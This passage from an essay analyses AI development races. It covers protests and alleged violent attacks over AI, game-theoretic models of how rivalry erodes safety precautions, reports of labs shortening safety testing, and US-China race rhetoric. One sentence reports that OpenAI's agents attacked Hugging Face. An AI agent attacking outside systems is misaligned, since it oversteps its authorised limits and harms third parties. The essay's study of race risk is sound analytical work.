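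In a February poll of 1,976 American adults by ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, 47 per cent said penalising Anthropic was overreach and 29 per cent said it was necessary for national security. The Pentagon found another supplier despite this public sympathy. One firm's refusal may change little as long as a rival will accept the work.

### Protest and attacks

Most opposition to AI is lawful. In November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and 40 went against the industry. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most powerful systems, holds peaceful demonstrations. Members of a smaller group, Stop AI, have turned to nonviolent civil disobedience, illegally blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested some of them.

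Two attacks took place in one week of April 2026. Prosecutors say a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco before dawn, setting a gate on fire. Less than an hour later, he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. No one was injured, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The Department of Justice's *Texas man faces multiple federal charges* alleges that police found him with kerosene and a document called "Your Last Warning", which opposed AI and advocated killing. The federal complaint also quotes him referring to "our impending extinction".

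If the allegations are true, his reasoning resembles that of de Garis's Terrans. But no court had ruled on his motive when he appeared in July. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Both accounts could be partly right, since a person in a mental health crisis can adopt an idea already in circulation.

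Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots into the house of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis who had supported a data centre project. His eight-year-old son was at home, but neither was hurt. The attacker left a note reading "No Data Centers". Police had arrested nobody when The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* appeared. The note suggests a local motive that need not involve fear of superintelligence.

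Local officials may be in more danger than executives. The Soufan Center (2026), which studies extremism, found some of the most threatening language around local decisions on data centres. It cites the researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who expects attackers to turn to unprotected officials as executives improve their security. He also thinks technology executives radicalise people with their own warnings, according to AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change*. He may be right, but we can hardly expect executives who believe the danger is real to hide it.

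### Escalation or ordinary politics

It is hard to judge from surveys how many people would support such attacks, because they ask about political violence in general rather than violence over AI. In YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026), 5 per cent of Americans said politicians are sometimes justified in calling for violence against their enemies, and 84 per cent said never. Support was higher in other polls, including one from 2025 in which 24 per cent said violence is justified in some instances. But *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from Ohio State's IDEA, reports that far fewer people endorse it when researchers ask follow-up questions about what they mean.

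So far the dispute looks mostly like ordinary politics, with a few violent incidents. Opponents of data centres are winning votes, which gives them a good reason to keep voting. AI safety advocates disagree among themselves about strategy and are far from forming a Terran army. Two attacks in a week are worrying, but they do not establish a trend, and nothing published about them points to an organised movement. The evidence of escalation would be much stronger if a group planned and claimed attacks, or if party leaders excused them.

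Low public support for violence offers only limited reassurance, because one person can carry out an assassination. But killing one executive would not stop AI development while several projects and governments pursue it. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic probably matters more for rival projects. A government can cut a company off from customers, and it can do so again whenever it distrusts a developer's goals for AI.

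## How hostility between projects leads them to neglect safety

Distrust of a competitor's goals can also make a project careless with its own AI. A project that expects a rival's success to be terrible may release a system it has barely tested, because it would rather take that risk than let the rival win. Its rivals may feel the same way about it, and each has to allow for the possibility that the others will neglect safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this argument into a mathematical model, and several later models extend or respond to it.

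### The 2013 model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ, with all values equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so raising s hurts a team's chance of winning as much as lowering c by the same amount. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

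The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 10, a team that drops all its precautions gains one point in a contest where capabilities can differ by up to ten points. If μ is 0.1, dropping them is enough to beat any fully careful rival.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's enmity toward that rival. Enmity ranges from 0, when the team does not care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Musk's fear of DeepMind implied high enmity, while OpenAI's promise to assist a trustworthy rival implied enmity close to 0 toward that rival.

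Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone. They begin with the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. They think this is close to real AI research, where people know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose that one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

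1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has.
2. Its own victory is worth s to it, and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the extra chance of winning is worth εse/μ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n. This gives s = μ/(en), and the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

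Competing AI teams usually stop cutting safety precautions before they have abandoned them all, because winning with a carelessly built AI is worth less. They cut more when they have more rivals. A team's own carelessness matters only if it wins, and a team with many rivals will probably lose, so it has less reason to be careful.

### A worked example

With two teams and μ = 1, the formula gives a safety level of s = 0.5 when enmity is e = 1, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If e falls to 0.5, s rises to 1 and the risk disappears. But 0.5 is the highest enmity at which both teams take full precautions, and at e = 0.6 the risk is 17 per cent. If there are five teams instead and e = 0.5, s is only 0.4 and the risk is 60 per cent, higher than for two teams at e = 1.

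The results change if the teams know more. Suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. A strong team expects to win and can afford to be careful, while a weak one has little to lose by taking risks. In equilibrium a team chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), or 1 if that is lower. The most capable team always wins, and the risk of disaster is

1 − μn / [(n + 1)(en − e + 1)]

as long as μ is below en − e + 1. Above that it is (en − e + 1)ⁿ / [(n + 1)μⁿ].

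If all capabilities are public, what matters is the leader's margin over the second team, Δ. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. It would then win with an AI worth slightly less than s − Δ, instead of accepting a rival's success worth s(1 − e). Overtaking doesn't pay if Δ is at least se, so the leader can raise its safety to Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without tempting anyone to pass it. Averaged over all possible margins, the risk when μ is at least e is

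1 − μ / [e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / [e(n + 1)μⁿ]

and when μ is below e it is just the first two terms. With μ = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Less enmity reduces the risk in every column, but the large improvement for two teams depends on neither knowing its own strength or its rival's. This knowledge raises the risk because a team that learns it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard.

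They also found that openness about capabilities can be worse than secrecy when enmity (e) is high and skill matters more (a higher μ). With two bitter enemies and μ = 2, the risk is 33 per cent if capabilities are private and 42 per cent if they are public. Having more teams can also reduce the risk. With private information, e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams but 1.3 per cent for five, since only weak teams take risks and the best of five is unlikely to be weak.

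### Weaknesses of the model

Everything in the model happens at once, so teams cannot watch a rival's progress, wait until they understand the technology better, or become more cautious after a near miss. This matters a good deal because in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where two firms can observe each other and adjust their speed, a high enough risk of disaster could make both hold back out of self-interest.

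The model also leaves out partial progress. The contest ends when the first AI arrives, whereas real developers release a new AI model every few months and can learn from accidents with the weaker ones. The model also assumes that all teams feel the same enmity towards each other, but in reality a project may trust one competitor and dread another. It doesn't include bargaining either, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce the danger by merging or agreeing on common aims.

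Another weakness is that e, which measures how much a team prefers its own success to a rival's, can reflect either distrust of the rival's goals or a desire for profit. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses the same measure and also describes it as the opportunity cost of losing. Two firms that agree completely about the future of AI could still have a high e if the winner takes the whole market, and making them like each other more would not help much.

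Even removing nearly all the enmity may not make the race safe. With two teams, μ = 1 and private information, the risk falls only to one in three as e approaches 0, even though the teams by then hardly care who wins. The risk remains because the weakest team would almost never win with full precautions, so it gives up almost nothing by dropping some of them. A slightly stronger team must then do the same to stay ahead of it, and so on up to the strongest. If e is exactly 0, no team gains by winning, and full precautions by every team are also an equilibrium, but the slightest preference for winning undoes that equilibrium unless something else holds the teams to it. With public information, the risk is about 10 per cent at e = 0.1 and disappears as e reaches 0.

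### Luck and secrecy

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the 2013 model but replace its n teams with two states and allow for luck. A state that leads by d in capability minus safety wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is what they call decisiveness. At m = 0, each state has an even chance of winning. As m grows, the leader's chance approaches certainty, as in the 2013 model, where the leader always wins. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning.

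This changes the finding about openness. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that publishing capabilities lowers the risk compared with keeping them private, except when decisiveness is high. In one case they plot, with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness (m) reaches 6. States that can see each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut precautions to get ahead if they find they are close. When luck matters a lot, a small cut to safety is unlikely to decide the race even between close rivals, so the first effect is stronger. But in their model, as in the earlier one, it is never safer for states to learn their own capabilities than for everyone to stay ignorant.

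They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which ideas will work, and higher once the path is clear. If AI follows that pattern, sharing information about capabilities would be most useful early and could become dangerous near the end. It is hard to tell how decisive the AI race is now. Developers are willing to spend billions on computing, which suggests they believe resources turn fairly reliably into better models, but the lead has changed hands often.

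Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If both states run dangerous tests during the race, each has less reason to be careful, because its precautions slow only itself and the other state's carelessness can still cause a disaster. In the two-team example with no information and no role for luck, making the loser's safety level count as much as the winner's raises the risk, by their formula, from 50 to 75 per cent at e = 1 and from zero to 25 per cent at e = 0.5.

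### Leaders and laggards

In the 2013 model with public information, close races are the most dangerous, because the leader takes more precautions as its lead grows. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper on races between states, found that a close race can be safer than an uneven one.

In one model, two states learn about a technology in steps, and in each period each decides whether to deploy it or wait. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. A state that waits may learn enough to make the technology completely safe, but its rival may win first.

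A laggard with poor technology gives up, and the race is fairly safe. A laggard that barely minds losing also waits. The danger comes from a laggard that hates losing and has technology just good enough to win if it gambles. If that state catches up, the risk falls because it can achieve the same performance with a version of the technology it understands better. The leader may also deploy early, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. The two models give different results because the second team never wins in the public version of the older model, where only the leader's precautions count, while a state in the newer model can win from behind by deploying first.

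This matters for policies such as the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Judging by Stafford and colleagues' model, the limits would reduce risk-taking if they left China hopelessly behind, but increase it if they left China a little behind and more hostile. Stafford and colleagues warn against using the result to decide whom to help or hinder, and think that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, higher enmity either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged.

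They also found that safety research can backfire. In one example, with e = 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if it has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Between 17 and 20 per cent the laggard holds back, and above 20 per cent the leader does too. Research that cut the danger from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore lead both states to deploy a version they would otherwise have held back, making a disaster more likely overall. Safety research is less likely to backfire between bitter enemies, because they already deploy the most powerful version and any improvement helps. These figures describe the safest equilibrium in each case, and real states may not reach it.

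### Developers who copy each other

All these models assume that projects calculate their best response to each other, but developers may simply imitate whatever seems to work. The Anh Han and colleagues published a model of this kind in 2020, which Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, describe and extend. Pairs of developers from a large population race each other. Some always take precautions and others never do. The careless ones work v times as fast but lose everything with probability p, and the more profitable habit spreads through the population. When the winner's prize is close, there are three possible outcomes:

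- If p is below 1 − 1/v, carelessness spreads, and developers as a group earn more that way.
- If p is between 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v), carelessness still spreads, although everyone would earn more if all were careful.
- If p is higher still, care spreads without any help.

If carelessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, the middle range of risk runs from 33 to 78 per cent. Regulation would help developers in that range, where they would otherwise harm themselves. When the prize is far off and developers live on the income from each new product, they can instead be too cautious where the risk is low.

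The first outcome in the list would be good only for developers. When a disaster happens in this model, careless developers lose their winnings and nobody else is harmed, so a 30 per cent chance of one can count as a good bet. The model also leaves out hostility between developers. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft paper, further objects that an evolutionary approach omits the participants' strategic choices, which matter in frontier AI, where a few projects watch each other closely. Cimpeanu and colleagues' own addition is more relevant to such a small industry. They found that carelessness spreads much less when a few developers have far more connections than the rest, which suggests that rules for those few could influence everyone.

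### How many competitors

Armstrong and colleagues thought that merging teams would usually reduce the danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion about firms in a market in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms moves resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Once the number of firms passes a certain threshold, firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Altman originally made a similar case to Musk for founding OpenAI.

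*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) presents a model in which a single developer is safest, two take the greatest risks, and further rivals make everyone more cautious, at least when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. The danger depends only on the least careful project, so the others gain no safety by holding back and take as much risk as it does.

The models differ because they make different assumptions about a project that cuts corners and then loses. In the 2013 model, its carelessness has no effect, so having more rivals makes recklessness less risky. In Polborn's model, a careless project can destroy everyone whether it wins or not, so extra rivals don't make recklessness much less risky. They do make it less useful, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a crowded contest. The gain in a project's chance of winning is proportional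 to (N − 1)/N² for N projects, which is 0.25 for two and 0.16 for five.

Polborn's assumption seems closer to the truth about AI. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while the race was still going on, and an AI could do much worse damage before anyone had won. Going from two projects to one is an improvement in both models. The models give different results for going from five to two, which is roughly what would happen if the United States and China each merged their leading laboratories.

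### Racing for the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the danger comes from wanting to win. In the paper's scenario, three laboratories advance from AI that automates the engineering of new models to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If one rule sets the pace for all three, it takes 69 months and the probability falls to about 4 per cent.

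The laboratories go too fast because each wants the commercial prize for finishing first and bears only part of the harm that its speed may cause. Gan calculates that the contest for the prize accounts for about 65 per cent of the extra catastrophe risk if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, and 44 per cent if that probability is 25 per cent. These shares are averages, because the result depends on which cause one removes first.

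The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of the competition so that laboratories would choose to go that fast. The model therefore offers a possible explanation for laboratories racing at that speed, but no evidence that they are. Still, it produces a very dangerous race without any hostility. Its laboratories have no opinion about each other's goals and only want to win the market.

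Gan doubts that one careful firm can do much to reduce risk. In Gan's model, if one laboratory slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than under a common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a single firm that credibly promises to go slowly, because its rivals would feel less pressure and slow down too. Rivals respond to restraint in both models, but the models differ on how strongly.

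In Gan's model, racing would still end in catastrophe more than half the time even if every laboratory had to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, five times the assumed level. The voluntary accord of September 2026 would not slow the race, because it lets each firm go as fast as it likes.

### What firms have done

Some evidence, from only a few cases, suggests that competition has had these effects in practice. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had drastically shortened its safety tests (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months to examine GPT-4, released in 2023, but only days for the newer o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said the tests had become less thorough and that OpenAI wanted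 to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

The sources were anonymous and were comparing two AI models, and testers may have learned to work faster since 2023. OpenAI says that it gives outside organisations early versions of its models, including some with fewer safeguards, to test for dangerous abilities. But good access does not make up for too little time, and the people who complained were also short of resources. If their account is accurate, OpenAI was giving up safety for speed because of its rivals, as the race models predict.

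Anthropic's case is better documented because the firm explained its decision in public. In 2023 it adopted a policy that set out which safeguards a model would need once it reached certain levels of ability. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed Anthropic to pause training of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind.

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew that promise. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the firm will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it did not make sense to make promises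 alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

This argument is close to the reasoning in the models, and it depends partly on distrust. If Anthropic believed that its rivals were just as careful and had equally good aims, it would expect to lose money and influence by pausing, but not to make the world less safe. The argument is also convenient for a company that needs sales, and someone who doubts that Anthropic is safer than its competitors has no reason to accept it.

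Competition was not the only reason for the change. Anthropic (2026) also said in a post that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that one firm could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards without government help. Those problems would exist even without rivals. Anthropic also wrote in the policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless competitors went ahead, had not yet arisen. Weakening a promise about the future is different from skipping tests on a model it was about to release, but the promise was meant for situations in which keeping it would be hard.

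Competition has also improved safety in some ways. Within months of Anthropic's first safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections against the misuse of its models to make weapons, at what it calls a reasonable cost. Anthropic's new policy requires regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some circumstances. This gives some support to Amodei's idea of a Race to the Top, at least for precautions that a firm can take without falling behind its rivals.

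Anthropic has not given up the stricter measures altogether. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments meant for situations in which Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are taking the same precautions. A firm that distrusts its rivals will rarely be that confident unless it has some way to check.

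## How talk of a race can create one

A project that cannot check on its rivals has to guess what they are doing. If it guesses that they are racing, it speeds up, which gives them a reason to race even if they had none before. The guess may have been wrong at first, but the project's response makes it true. The sociologist Robert Merton named this kind of belief a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948.

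In a security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950, steps one state takes for its own safety, such as building weapons, make other states less safe, so they respond in kind even if nobody wants a conflict. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. This is true of AI, since the same system can look for flaws in a country's own software or in its enemy's. AI is also hard to measure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that states can count planes and missiles but have only rough tests of what an AI can do, so each side may form a different view of who is ahead.

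Moderate suspicion can lead two states to race even if both would prefer that neither did. In a simple example, each state chooses between going slowly and racing. Each gets 4 points if both go slowly, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it goes slowly while the other races. If a state puts the chance that its rival is racing at p, it expects 4 − 4p points from going slowly and 3 − p from racing, so racing is better when p is above 1/3.

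If racing alone is worth 5 points instead of 3, because the winner could dominate the loser, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and reassuring news about the rival no longer helps prevent a race. Much of the argument about the AI race is over which of these two situations the United States and China are in.

### The German atomic bomb

German chemists split the uranium atom in Berlin in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, feared that Germany would build a bomb, and in August 1939 he helped draft a warning to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed. The fear was reasonable, because Germany had some of the world's best nuclear physicists and had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized.

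In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German nuclear programme, told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that a bomb would take years, and Germany settled for modest research on a reactor. That summer the United States set up the Manhattan Project, which came to employ about 125,000 people and cost about $2 billion.

In November 1944, the Alsos mission, a team of American soldiers and scientists looking for German nuclear work, found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in newly captured Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and had not even achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the Americans had done two years earlier. Goudsmit later recalled telling an army officer how good it was that the United States would not have to use its own bomb. The officer replied that if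 the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

By then the factories were largely built, and the project had other purposes. The war with Japan continued, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. Some officials were also thinking about the Soviet Union. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the project once he knew that Germany had no bomb, later wrote that the project's commander, General Leslie Groves, had said in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

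The United States believed it was racing Germany to build an atomic bomb, but Germany had mostly dropped out. This belief did not cause Germany to race, because Germany knew too little about the American project to respond to it. The project did, however, give the Soviet Union a strong reason to start racing. Soviet spies were reporting from inside it, and Stalin ordered a crash programme after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later.

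### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. Many politicians treated these estimates of Soviet production capacity as forecasts of how many missiles the Soviets would build.

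The US Air Force and politicians on both sides gained from the scare. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap" in 1960. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted the West to think his country stronger than it was, and he added to the scare in 1959 by boasting that a single factory had turned out 250 missiles in a year.

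In September 1961, after studying photographs from the first American spy satellites, the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet missiles in place to between 10 and 25. Even that was too high. The Soviet Union had about four ready at its one operational base, while the United States already had dozens.

The Kennedy administration knew by early 1961 that the missile gap was doubtful, but it ordered more missiles anyway, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 new Minuteman missiles. American officials publicly exposed Khrushchev's bluff, and in 1962 he put shorter-range missiles in Cuba. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, though it had other reasons to build them, including its retreat over Cuba. But Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of those years, said in 1967 that the United States would not have built so large an arsenal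 if it had known more about Soviet plans, and that each side's build-up had fed the other's.

### Who gains from an AI race

In 2017, three years before OpenAI released GPT-3, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The New Yorker reported the episode, and Yi-Ling Liu retells it in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article based on the paper *When the Chips Are Down* (2026). Liu wrote the paper with Coleman Snell, Shakeel Hashim and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge.

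They trace how technology firms cited China to argue for whatever they wanted at the time. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, pressed for a bigger Pentagon AI budget and won large contracts. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI plan, including as a reason to loosen copyright rules. Anthropic and Nvidia both use the same argument in the dispute over chip sales that Justen described, Anthropic to seek tighter limits and Nvidia to seek looser ones.

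That record is a good reason to check the claims, but it does not make them false. Szilard also wanted government money for uranium research, and he was sincere. People who deny there is a race also have interests of their own. In September 2026, Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that American calls to slow AI down and to speed it up were both meant to contain China. The Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed their view with approval in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026).

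### What the two governments want

The American government openly calls the contest a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and that the administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan. In a clip that Brookings (2026) played in June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially" and that America must keep its lead. In September, Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

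Officials disagree about what winning would mean. The Biden administration limited China's access to chips partly because it feared that China might reach AGI first. Several of Trump's advisers have doubted that AGI is close. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, and another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". The Trump administration has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which makes far more sense if the race is for customers than if it is for superintelligence.

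China's plans are mostly about putting AI to use. In 2017 its government alarmed Washington by setting a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. But its main current programme, AI+, is meant to spread AI through manufacturing, science, health care and other fields, and Liu found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment think tank says that Xi Jinping sees AI as something that helps a huge number of industries, whereas Americans judge every development by whether it brings AGI closer.

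Spending seems to fit this contrast. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, has raised about $2 billion in all. ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) cites an estimate that China has one-seventh of America's computing power. But this shortage is poor evidence that China's ambitions are modest, because it is partly the result of American export controls, which keep the best chips out of China. A Chinese government desperate to build superintelligence might have just as few of them.

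After the United States relaxed its export controls on the H200, China restricted imports of the chip to protect its own chipmakers. If its government thought the next two years would decide the AI race, it would presumably have bought as many as it could. According to Liu, China also has not brought the country's computing power under central control, as a state-led effort to build AGI would require. It could have a secret programme, but the hardware and electricity needed for one on that scale would be hard to hide.

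### Is China racing?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the fullest case that China is not racing for a permanent lead in AI. He accepts, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that AI may at some point allow the leader to keep its advantage indefinitely. But he describes the story that China is racing for such a lead as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In 2025, he and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, argued in The Wire China that most of Beijing's influential advisers did not expect AGI soon, and that the real race to AGI was between American companies.

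Events have weakened part of this case. In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors in May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appeared devoted to building AGI. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) quotes the head of Xiaomi's AI model, who told officials and investors in March that there was now an "actionable path" to AI that improves itself. By November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). ChinaTechNews states that Chinese laboratories are as focused on superintelligence as American ones, but gives little evidence. Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence, which seems closer to what their leaders have said. Those leaders also have investors to impress, as Altman did in 2017.

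The Chinese laboratories may also expect to reach AGI by a different route. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to come gradually, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans imagine a sudden explosion of intelligence in software. She suspects that each country imagines the future its own strengths would produce, given China's factories and the United States' chips.

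Chinese officials have meanwhile started to discuss the dangers that worry American researchers. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The article did not call for slowing down. Someone who believes in an intelligence explosion has reason both to fear it and to want to get there first, so the article could precede either restraint or a race.

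Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore still seems right about the Chinese state, but his claim about the companies was better supported in 2025 than it is now. The distinction between state and company also offers less protection in China than elsewhere, because Beijing could take control of the leading laboratories if it changed its mind.

### What people in both countries want

Surveys suggest little public support for an all-out race. In spring 2025 Gallup polled American adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Liu lists the group among those who encouraged the idea of a race with China. Eighty per cent of respondents wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and 9 per cent wanted development to go as fast as possible. But nearly four in five also thought it important for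 America to have more advanced AI than other countries. People evidently want both to lead and to be careful, and in answering they did not have to choose between caution and losing to China.

Chinese opinion is harder to judge. In an Ipsos poll from 2024, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said AI products do more good than harm, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. But people can be enthusiastic about AI without wanting to beat the United States to superintelligence, and online polls in China reach mostly educated people in cities.

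Experts disagree about how fast AI should progress. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, about 35 per cent said slower progress would make them more optimistic about the future, 38 per cent said faster, and the rest preferred the current pace. But at a meeting in Beijing in 2024, some prominent Chinese and Western scientists jointly proposed "red lines" that no AI should cross, including helping people to design weapons of mass destruction. These scientists had chosen to attend a meeting about safety, so they may not be typical of their colleagues.

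### Which parts are real

American laboratories are racing each other for customers, staff and investment, and would do so even if China did not exist. Chinese laboratories are trying to catch up with them, and some want AGI. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the gap in performance at around 3 per cent in October. The figure comes from a state newspaper, and a few points on a test can represent months of work, but the companies are clearly competing. The two governments also compete over chips, exports and military uses of AI.

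The claim that China has a state programme to reach superintelligence first is still a presumption, and so is the claim that whoever wins could then dominate everyone else. Sheehan told Thompson that specialists in nuclear security find the claim about dominance very hard to accept, though he also thinks the United States and China really are in a prisoner's dilemma.

The presumption already has effects. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when Washington published its Action Plan in 2025. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. When Amodei called for a global slowdown in September 2026, he also wanted tighter limits on China's access to computing power. Chinese state media called the proposal a ploy to hold their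 country back. Washington can now alarm Beijing both by speeding up and by proposing to slow down. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes American controls and the Chinese response as a snowball effect.

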